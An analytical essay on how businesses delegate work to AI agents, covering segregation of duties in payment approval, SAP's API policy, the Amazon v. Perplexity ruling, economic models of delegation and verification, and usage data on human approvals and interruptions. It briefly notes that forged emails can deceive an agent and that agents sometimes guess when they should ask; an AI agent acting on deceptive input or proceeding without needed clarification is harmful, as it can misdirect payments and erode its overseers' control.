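The protection lost can be large. Suppose the clerk and the manager would each miss one forged email in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would let through one forgery in a hundred. An agent that also misses one in ten, and uses the same judgement for both steps, would let through one in ten. A service account with both roles causes the same problem, and is easier to create by accident because nobody has to share a login.

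The company can fix the rule by applying it to agents as well as people, so that an agent that helped create a payment may not help release it, whoever's login it uses. The ledger can enforce this only if it can identify which agent acted, which is a strong practical reason for tokens to carry the agent's name as well as the user's. More simply, the manager could release payments with a login that no agent can use. Giving the manager a separate agent helps less than it seems to if both agents run on the same model, because an email that deceives one may well deceive the other.

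### The user, the employer and the vendor

In practice, the clerk, her employer and the ledger software's vendor can all claim a say in the agent's permissions. The clerk can argue that she already has the right to build payment batches and is only choosing a different way to do it. Her employer can reply that the account belongs to the company, which gave it to her for her work and will suffer if the wages go unpaid. The vendor controls the software's interfaces and licenses them on its own terms, so it may refuse an agent that both the clerk and her employer want.

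SAP did roughly that in an API policy published on 27 April 2026. In section 2.2.2, SAP (2026) prohibits using its programming interfaces with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through architectures, data services or pathways that it has endorsed for the purpose. It also restricts large-scale data extraction. SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the policy. A conventional program that sends the same documented requests every night can carry on, but the ban covers the clerk's agent because it decides for itself which requests to send.

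SAP gives system load as one reason. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the SAP user group ASUG, reports SAP software architect Christof Momm's explanation that an agent that knows little about a system tends to work by trial and error, so it makes many more calls than a person would. In some products, traffic grew so sharply that SAP had to slow down certain customers to protect others on the same system. Momm also cited security, pointing to attacks on widely used AI components and to weaknesses specific to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind many connectors.

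The remaining reason is SAP's data model, which defines business objects such as orders and invoices and the links between them. In a sponsored article, SAP argues that an agent tracing a sales order through delivery and billing to the ledger takes in that model along with the customer's own data. According to Constellation Research's *How much oxygen will SAP's new API suck up at Sapphire?*, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said the company would offer the model on its platform "but we are going to protect that".

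These reasons support different rules. Caps on requests would prevent much of the load, and access tokens with narrow permissions would reduce much of the security risk, whether the caller was an agent or a conventional program. Protecting the data model does require limits on agents that explore, but the data model is SAP's asset, and it is hard to see what a customer gains from protecting it.

### What customers objected to, and what changed

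Many customers' first complaint was that they couldn't tell what the policy allowed. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* criticises SAP for not publishing a list of endorsed routes, and reports the view that SAP should formally make its documentation part of the contract before using it to govern customers' systems. SAP's own tools added to the confusion. SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter* documents a feature that lets agents use a customer's custom-built applications, but warns that the feature is not an endorsed architecture under section 2.2.2. *New SAP API Policy*, from the German-speaking user group DSAG, says that existing integrations appeared to be safe but asks SAP to write that protection into the policy.

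Others objected to the control the policy gives SAP. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* describes SAP as separating the customer's ownership of the data from the technical pathways to it. A company may own the entries in its ledger and still need SAP's agreement on how an agent reads them. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* urged technology chiefs to push back and warned of a "2027 pricing cliff" that SAP had yet to discuss.

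In May, the trade publication Techzine made the most detailed case against SAP. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, was then saying that outside agents had to work through Joule, SAP's own AI assistant, using a protocol called Agent2Agent (A2A). The outside agent would interpret the clerk's goal and send a request to Joule, which would then interpret the request. Techzine argued that this adds cost and delay, and that the steps could vary between runs, even in a process that must run the same way every time. Saueressig answered that fixed processes should use ordinary automation through the public interfaces. Techzine pointed out, however, that the policy didn't let outside agents call those interfaces.

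Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running internal workflows, took a more open approach. According to Techzine, Salesforce's Headless 360 lets outside agents call its data, workflows and actions directly, with more than 60 new MCP tools. ServiceNow's Action Fabric similarly opens its workflows and approval chains to any agent. In both cases, the customer chooses the AI and the platform carries out predefined actions. This openness needn't weaken segregation of duties. If the predefined action for a payment includes the finance manager's release, an outside agent can start the process but can't skip that step.

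SAP has since softened its position in practice. By early July it had begun to let customers connect agents through other companies' MCP servers, the programs that offer connector actions to an agent. Customers who do so must follow the API policy, enforce authentication on every connection and respect the limits on requests, and they bear full responsibility for security. Momm called this "their own risk". The condition is slightly circular, because the API policy appears to forbid such connections. However, SAP's slides for a webinar on 30 June list third-party MCP access among its reference architectures, which suggests that the company counts it as an endorsed route. In the slides, SAP also promises to talk to the customer before imposing any restriction and not to block access automatically.

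The 9 June enforcement date that worried many customers applied to a single interface for extracting data in bulk. SAP issued a patch that blocks this interface, and customers may suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. In October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, told a journalist that the company's agent gateway gave outside agents "full interoperability" (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). He also said that Joule Work, the plain-language interface SAP had planned for late 2026, was now generally available. Outside agents can therefore reach SAP's software by more routes than in April, but SAP still decides which routes are allowed.

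SAP's policy may also apply to an agent that works through the screen. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Salesforce demonstrated an agent entering suppliers into SAP on its own. Salesforce argued that the agent had used the ordinary user interface, through service accounts, and had not called the protected programming interfaces directly. Experts disagreed about whether this broke the policy. Section 2.2.2 covers only API use, but the policy separately forbids getting around its controls through "impersonation techniques, or similar mechanisms". SAP could argue that this prohibition covers software posing as a person at a screen.

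### Amazon v. Perplexity

A software owner that can't block an agent by technical means may try to stop it in court. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it browses the site through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity did not comply, and Comet did not send the signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

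Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Mondaq reports that the judge barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

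On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) concentrates on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to gain access. It concluded that the user accesses the site, with the Assistant's help, because the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers.

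Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions are Perplexity's. This argument has some merit, since the user asks for a product and Perplexity's system works out how to navigate the site. The court didn't deny that Perplexity sends instructions, but it held that sending them isn't the same as entering Amazon's computers. Amazon also cited a 2016 case in which the court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after being told to stop, but that decision assumed access without discussing it.

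Smith also reasoned that the Act is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. If Perplexity were breaking in, its users might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place in September, but the ruling settles less than a business might hope. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue one of first impression, meaning the court had no earlier decision to follow, and stresses that the answer depended on the facts presented. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the case goes on. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering the site itself.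 The user's browser was central to the reasoning. An agent on its provider's cloud computer, as OpenAI's dots are, may contact a website directly from the provider's machines, and a court could treat that differently.

Smith wrote in a footnote that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. SAP's policy is part of its product documentation, so a ruling about hacking gives little protection to a customer who ignores the policy. SAP can still enforce whatever its contracts allow and cut off the connection.

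The opinion doesn't deal with workplace accounts. An Amazon shopper holds her own account, but the clerk's account comes from her employer, which may have forbidden outside agents. If the person using the agent is the one who "accesses" the ledger, then under the reasoning that protected Perplexity, the question is whether the clerk was authorised. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) would probably help her. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the same Act, because he was entitled to use the database. But the case was about using access for a bad purpose, not about giving a login to software. The decision also wouldn't stop her employer from dismissing her.

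### Who invests under each rule

Courts and contracts can allocate control over agents in several ways, and the allocation affects what people are willing to build. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse this with an economic model. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority, which she can revoke, to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. The agent acts in her name and within her permissions. The right covers only how she uses the account and gives her no new powers within it.

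The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each party first makes investments that are worth little outside the relationship and that no contract can fully specify. The user sets up workflows and ways of monitoring the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform works on fraud prevention and stability. They then bargain over the value created. Zhang and Xu divide it using the Shapley value, which gives each party the value it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

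Under platform control, the software vendor may refuse any agent. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company can spend €100 fitting an agent to its ledger, which would create €240 of value. The project needs the company, the agent provider and the vendor, so each receives a third of that value, or €80. The company would lose €20, so it doesn't invest, although the project would have produced a net gain of €140. Economists call this problem hold-up, because once the company has spent the money, the vendor can demand a share in return for not blocking the agent. The provider underinvests for the same reason. It would be hold-up if SAP raised prices steeply after customers had built their agents around its endorsed routes.

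Under user control, the account holder may use an agent without the platform's permission. If the company and the provider can create the full €240 without the vendor's consent, the Shapley value gives them €120 each, and the company invests. But the provider then spends too little on safety. Suppose a €50 safeguard would prevent €200 of expected damage, with €30 of that damage falling on the provider and the rest on the vendor and other customers. The provider would not spend €50 to avoid a €30 loss. The vendor's share of the new value also drops to zero in this example, so it has little reason to make its software work better with agents.

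Zhang and Xu's preferred compromise is certified delegation. An agent qualifies by meeting standards that others can check, for things such as user authorisation, audit records, security and limits on requests and data. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it may refuse any agent that fails the standards. The company and the provider can then invest without fear of an arbitrary veto, and the provider has to pay for the safeguards to gain access. In simulations, certified delegation loses less value than either extreme, but Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for illustration, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be for accounting software. In the model, more user control works better where the user's and provider's efforts create most of the value, and more platform control works better where the main concern is privacy or harm to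 third parties.

SAP's endorsed routes look a little like certification, and the conditions for third-party MCP servers resemble Zhang and Xu's list. But SAP writes the standard, can change it, and sells agents that compete with the ones it admits. Certification would protect customers from hold-up only if SAP had no discretion over an agent once it had passed, which probably requires someone else to certify agents.

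The model treats the user and the account holder as the same person, but in a business, the company holds the account and the clerk only operates it. Even a strong right to delegate would therefore belong to the employer, and the clerk would still need its permission to connect an agent. There is good reason to leave that decision with the company, because a certifier can check whether an agent keeps proper logs but can't know that a particular clerk and finance manager must never share an agent.

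## How do people and agents divide the work in practice?

Permissions limit what an agent may do. People can limit it further by requiring approval for each step or stopping it partway, and a company that runs an agent can see from its records how often they do either. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents first.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but nearly all of them were programming. The public programming interface, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents, covers many kinds of work, but there the researchers could see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of these calls. For privacy reasons, nobody read the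 underlying conversations, so a Claude model did the classifying.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve actions one by one, but the user can choose full automatic approval instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

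People can trust the agent more and also stop it more often. Anthropic explains its figures by saying that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose the clerk's agent asks her before every step. When it proposes to pay the contractor, she says no at the prompt, and there is nothing to interrupt. A few months later, she no longer approves each step but watches the list of payments as it grows. She sees the contractor's name and presses stop. Her objection is the same, but it now counts as an interruption in a session that counts as fully automatic.

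The explanation is plausible, but other things could also raise both numbers. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the start from people who tried the product for a week. Some were probably just changing a default they had never liked. If turns run longer without prompts, people also have more time to interrupt each one, so interruptions per turn can rise even if nobody is watching more closely.

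Anthropic's model also sorted half a million interruptions and half a million completed turns by reason. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
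| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 9% suggests that many people who had stopped approving steps were still at the screen. It is not a rate of errors caught, because only about a third of the interruptions clearly corrected or informed the agent.

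On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About six in ten of its stops were to get a choice, a clarification or an approval from the user. The usage data can't show whether it asked at the right moments, and agents in the experiments described earlier often guessed when they should have asked.

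Watching for trouble suits programming because a programmer who steps in late can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Payments are harder to undo, so even an experienced clerk would need to keep at least one approval step before the money leaves.

The February measure may also be out of date. It separated sessions with full automatic approval from the rest. Auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls a middle path, fits neither group well, because its sessions have few human approvals but a second model does the checking.

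### How far people let agents run

The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Sessions by its own staff also support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

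Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success at 50% on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that this figure and its own aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how hard a task is and Anthropic's measures how long an agent runs. Some of the gap may also reflect prudence rather than unused capacity, because a programmer can throw away a failed attempt, but nobody would leave the ledger to an agent that had only an even chance of success.

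The tool calls from the public interface are more relevant to business software outside programming, but they provide limited evidence about it. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Across all fields, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

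The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts actions rather than tasks. If an agent reads 120 invoices, orders and emails and then submits one payment batch, only about 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, even though the whole run led up to that payment. The 73% figure may make human oversight look weaker than it is, since a customer may have people review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

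People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Agents may get somewhat less autonomy when the stakes are higher. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that sent meeting reminders or watched an inbox for urgent messages scored 1.7 for risk and above 7 for autonomy, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. But agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored only 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real. If they were, the risk score looks too low.

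### AI writes the code and people steer it

AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind, but people still direct or correct most of the work, according to figures the lab released in October 2026. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI had completed 91.3% of the lab's code changes as of September, but that only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to add a finished change to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. The other 88.1% still needed a person to set the direction, correct the agent over several rounds or rewrite core parts by hand.

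"Fully autonomous" means fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so a change still counts if a programmer asked for it, looked at it and sent it back once. The 88% is an equally broad category, which includes both people who typed three short messages and people who rewrote a module. If both percentages count the same changes, AI wrote and people steered about 79% of them, by far the most common arrangement at the lab.

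Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but it finds no significant acceleration in the research process as a whole. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He could be right even if people still direct most of the changes.

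The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with developers reviewing the result. Other firms were not far behind in 2025. In a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code that year. These percentages don't measure how much of the decision-making programmers handed over to AI.

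### Microsoft's four patterns

Microsoft says programmers have moved through four patterns of work with AI in roughly four years. At first the programmer is an author, and AI suggests the next line. Next, as an editor, the programmer describes a feature in ordinary language, then reviews and corrects the agent's full draft. A director writes a specification, hands over an entire task and evaluates the finished product without reviewing every step. An orchestrator runs several agents at once on a shared list of jobs, sets policy and decides where to intervene.

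Microsoft calls the patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", meaning that a company should choose whichever fits the work. But the same article says each pattern became possible only because the previous one existed, and that the same progression now takes only months across office work. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in customers believing they are on a path towards using more of them.

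The usage data support the cautious reading. Microsoft's example of the director pattern is Claude Code, but in Anthropic's figures even experienced users ran most of their sessions without full automatic approval, and half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds. That sounds more like how an editor works. Those figures are nearly a year old and habits may have changed, but DeepMind's are from September 2026, and a lab that builds frontier models ought to be further along than most businesses. Microsoft also points out that autonomous agents write nearly all of Anthropic's internal code, but people can still step in several times a session when agents write the code, as Anthropic's staff were still doing in December 2025.

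In Microsoft's survey, 58% of AI users said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, but this doesn't show who made the decisions in that work either.

The article is more convincing on when a task is ready to hand over. Microsoft asks for a clear specification, a measurable standard of good work and feedback that doesn't need a person at every step. Programming often has all three, because compilers and tests can check code automatically. Parts of the clerk's job do too. An agent can compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and a simple program can check the comparison. But there is no such test for whether the packaging supplier will accept another week's delay. In the same payment run, the clerk might therefore be a director for the matching and an author for the ranking.

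### What is left for people to do

Benoit Schillings (2026), a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, says in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* that the programmer's job is moving from writing code to specifying, verifying and designing systems. He is talking about software, but the reasons people and agents stop each other's work suggest a similar shift for the clerk.

She still sets the goal, and she has to keep setting it after the agent has started. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, and an accounts agent that found €26,000 left and a €28,000 packaging invoice would have a similar question for her. She also supplies context. The warehouse may have told her about the damaged machine parts by phone, so the agent won't find that in the records. Programmers interrupted most often to supply this kind of missing context.

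The agent also sends exceptions back to her, such as disputed bills, changed bank details and suppliers who appear twice in the file. When she worked by hand, these were scattered among dozens of easy invoices. If the agent takes the easy ones, the invoices left for her are harder on average, and a manager who counts invoices per hour will conclude that she has slowed down.

People also have to check the agent's work, and this checking can grow as the agent produces more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the effort programmers saved in writing code shifted to the colleagues who reviewed it.

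Explaining is easy to overlook because it happens after the software has finished. When the electricity company calls to ask why nobody has paid, the clerk will have to explain.

### When AI advises, decides or directs

How hard it is to explain an outcome depends on who had the power to decide it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used every day: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring, marketing or supply chains. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. Most of the systems recommended diagnoses, judged loan applications or drew up schedules. They show how a machine's decision affects people with different roles in the process, although they were not agents that could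 be given a goal in a sentence.

The doctors used the software as an assistant. It flagged a possible bleed on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor made the decision and answered for it. Doctors wanted it to help with checking. One radiologist wished the program would show when it might perform poorly, for instance when an image didn't match its training data. Experts wanted a brief signal they could compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed the reasoning explained, but the software gave everyone the same output.

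At the banks, the software approved or refused the loan, and an employee told the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he could only tell them he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen the software refuse loans without taking into account the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They could do little to add that information, let alone change the result.

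Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI system now has authority over. As a remedy, they propose explanations that workers can pass on to customers. A refused customer wants to know what would have to change for the answer to be yes, so a confidence score is of little use to them.

In the remaining group, the AI acted as a manager in that people were expected to do what it said. It assigned work to two crew members at a chain, and someone came by to check whether they were following its assignments. One of them wondered why the same colleague always ended up at the bar. He wanted to question the pattern over weeks, and an explanation of a single day's schedule wouldn't have let him do that. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, which he now had much less reason to do. A supply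 chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

The recruiting director's case is closest to an office with agents. His software only made recommendations, so it was nominally an assistant. But his team usually followed them, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. As he put it, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues classify a system that recommends by how people in the workplace treat it. It is a manager if they are expected to follow its recommendations and justify any departure, and an assistant if overriding it is a normal part of the job.

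The study is small, and each position appears in only one line of work. All the assistants were in medicine and all the arbiters in banking, so some of the contrast may come from the professions. Doctors have long training and a recognised right to overrule a machine, which hourly crew members lack. The interviews show that these positions exist and what they are like for the people in them, but not how common each is.

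The clerk doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Unlike the banker, she chose to start the agent and told it what she wanted, so the electricity company can fairly expect more of her than an apology. But if the agent never showed her how it ranked the invoices, she may know as little about the reason as the banker did. The agent is advising the finance manager if her director treats holding back a batch as ordinary care. But if she must justify in writing each batch she stops and none that she releases, the agent is directing her work, even though payments still need her approval.

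## When does handing over a task pay, and who then holds real authority?

A finance manager who must justify every batch she stops, but none that she releases, still formally has the final say. Economists have studied positions like hers for decades, mostly with a human subordinate rather than software. Their work explains why people hand over tasks and how they can lose control by doing so.

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided agency costs, the costs of acting through someone else, into three parts: what the superior spends on watching the subordinate, what the subordinate spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the subordinate still doesn't do quite what the superior would have done. Handing over a task pays when it saves more than these costs combined. In the invoice example, they would include the minutes the finance manager spends reading the batch,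 the expense of keeping logs for her, and the harm if the electricity bill goes unpaid.

A contract that said what to do in every case could remove the remaining loss, but no contract does. Economists therefore call contracts incomplete, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that a great deal then depends on who may decide what the contract leaves open. Zhang and Xu's model of delegation rights rests on the same idea. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) extends it to the design of AI systems. Developers cannot specify everything an agent should pursue, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what a capable agent is optimising. Developers can in principle build agents that don't shirk, so that familiar agency cost may shrink. An employer supervises a human clerk partly to make sure she is working, whereas nearly all the supervision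 of an AI agent goes into finding out whether it is working on the right thing.

### How a manager can keep the signature and lose the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some of the projects are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, worth aB to her on average, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because the proposal is worth something and doing nothing is worth zero. Before subtracting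 the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

The first term comes from decisions she really makes and the second from decisions she only signs.

Suppose the finance manager understands one batch in ten well enough to choose for herself (E = 0.1). The agent has a proposal ready 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and its proposals are worth 80% of her own best choice (a = 0.8). She decides 10% of the batches herself, and the agent's proposal determines the outcome for another 81%. She has full formal authority because she could overrule any proposal, but the agent has most of the real authority.

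Studying more batches would gain her little. If she studied half of them properly instead of a tenth, she would do five times the reading, and the expected value would rise from about 0.75B to 0.86B. If the agent improved until e and a were both 0.95, the same extra reading would gain her only 0.04B. Her reason to read the proposals weakens as they improve, so a sensible and conscientious manager may end up approving almost everything.

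Having too many subordinates or too little time has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less thoroughly when a decision is urgent, so a batch that arrives an hour before the bank's cut-off will probably get less attention than the same batch a day earlier. They also show that a superior who lets the subordinate act first will overrule him afterwards only when the gain outweighs the effort and expense of reversing what he did. A phone number in a customer record is easy to correct, so she keeps most of her control if she reviews such changes later. She keeps much less if she reviews a payment after the bank has sent it.

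Even an uninformed superior can sometimes protect herself. In a variant of the model, one project would cause her a loss, and she can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that it isn't that project. The finance manager could likewise reject any batch containing new bank details unless it comes with the supplier's confirmation, obtained through a phone number already on file. She would need to know which evidence to demand, but she wouldn't have to study every invoice.

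Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for loosening control. Subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so she can gain by giving up formal authority, or by taking on so many subordinates that she can't interfere much. This argument applies poorly to AI agents. An agent doesn't normally search the invoices less thoroughly because the manager rejected yesterday's batch. A company that keeps the right to approve an agent's payments therefore uses some of the manager's time but probably loses little of the agent's effort. But if the manager always sides with the agent, the clerk may stop phoning the warehouse to ask about damaged parts.

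The agent's vendor can also hold some of the real authority. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) describes "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation changed. After alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values its developer has chosen, Meta's Llama changed its recommendation much less readily. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid. Managers remain responsible for the decision but can't alter that training. This may matter little for the invoices, since a stated cash reserve leaves the agent less to weigh. It could matter more when a recommendation favours employees over customers, or the reverse, and the manager assumes that ranking is neutral.

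### Doing the task, delegating it, or delegating and checking

The person who should check an agent's work is often the person who delegated it, and she may have her own reasons not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She chooses the option that is best for her, and the firm bears the consequences of her choice.

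In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, in arbitrary units, while the firm gains 14 or loses 12. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − efficiency) in effort, which is 2.5 for a worker of efficiency 0.5. The firm bears 30% of her effort costs, and running the AI costs nothing.

If the worker does the task by hand, her payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the firm's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 6.75. If she delegates without checking, she gets 3.1 and the firm gets 4.9. Delegating makes success ten percentage points less likely, which lowers her payoff by 1.4 but saves her 2.5 in effort. The same drop lowers the firm's payoff by 2.6, and the firm saves only 0.75. She can therefore gain from delegating while the firm loses, even if she is not careless and does not overrate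 the AI.

Checking can reverse the firm's loss if she is good at it. When the AI makes an error, she detects it with probability

1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where s is her checking effort, from 0 to 1, and α is her checking ability. Effort costs her s. At full effort, a worker of ability 0.25 finds a third of the errors, a worker of ability 1 finds two thirds, and a worker of ability 2 finds four fifths.

Finding an error is worth 8 to the worker. Redoing the task takes 2.5 and gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, and that chance is worth 10.5. The AI errs 35% of the time, so checking gains her 2.8 times her chance of detection, minus her effort s. The first small amount of effort returns 5.6α per unit. If α is below about 0.18, she gets back less than she puts in, so she rationally doesn't check at all. The table gives the results when each worker chooses her best level of effort.

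| Way of working | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegating unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegating and checking, ability 0.25 | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Delegating and checking, ability 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegating and checking, ability 2 | 83% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

Huang and colleagues limit ability to the range from 0 to 1 in this example, so the last row extends their formula to an unusually strong checker. The worker of ability 0.25 does check the agent's work, but the firm is still worse off than if she had worked by hand. The firm breaks even only at an ability of about 0.37. A company therefore can't conclude that delegation benefits it just because its staff check the agent's work. It also can't rely on them to notice when delegation leaves it worse off, since the worker does better by delegating in every one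 of these cases.

### Why a small change can tip the balance

A worker's payoff in this model changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. If delegating one task is better for her than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still, so she delegates everything or nothing. A slight change in her circumstances can switch her from one to the other. For someone too weak at checking to bother with it, the switch comes at an efficiency of 0.72. As efficiency drops below that level, she goes from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it, and the firm's payoff falls from about 7.1 to 4.9.

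Her checking effort can change more smoothly. At an efficiency of 0.5, where she always delegates, it rises gradually from zero once her ability passes 0.18.

An improvement in the AI can also cause the switch and leave the firm worse off. Suppose a faster worker has an efficiency of 0.8 but is no good at checking. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she prefers to work by hand, and the firm gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, she delegates everything, and the firm gets 6.2. The firm gets back to 7.2 only when the AI succeeds in nearly 74% of tasks.

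Firms can respond by giving workers a larger stake in the outcome, but it may have to be very large. A worker of efficiency 0.5 would prefer working by hand to unchecked delegation only if the difference between success and failure were worth more than 25 to her. It is worth 26 to the firm. A firm that can observe checking could pay for it directly, but a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability at which she starts to check only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.14. In practice, a firm may observe only how long she had the page open. Huang and colleagues find that improving a worker's checking ability is usually a cheaper way to reach a given standard than making her faster, if both improvements cost the same per unit, but it is not known whether they do.

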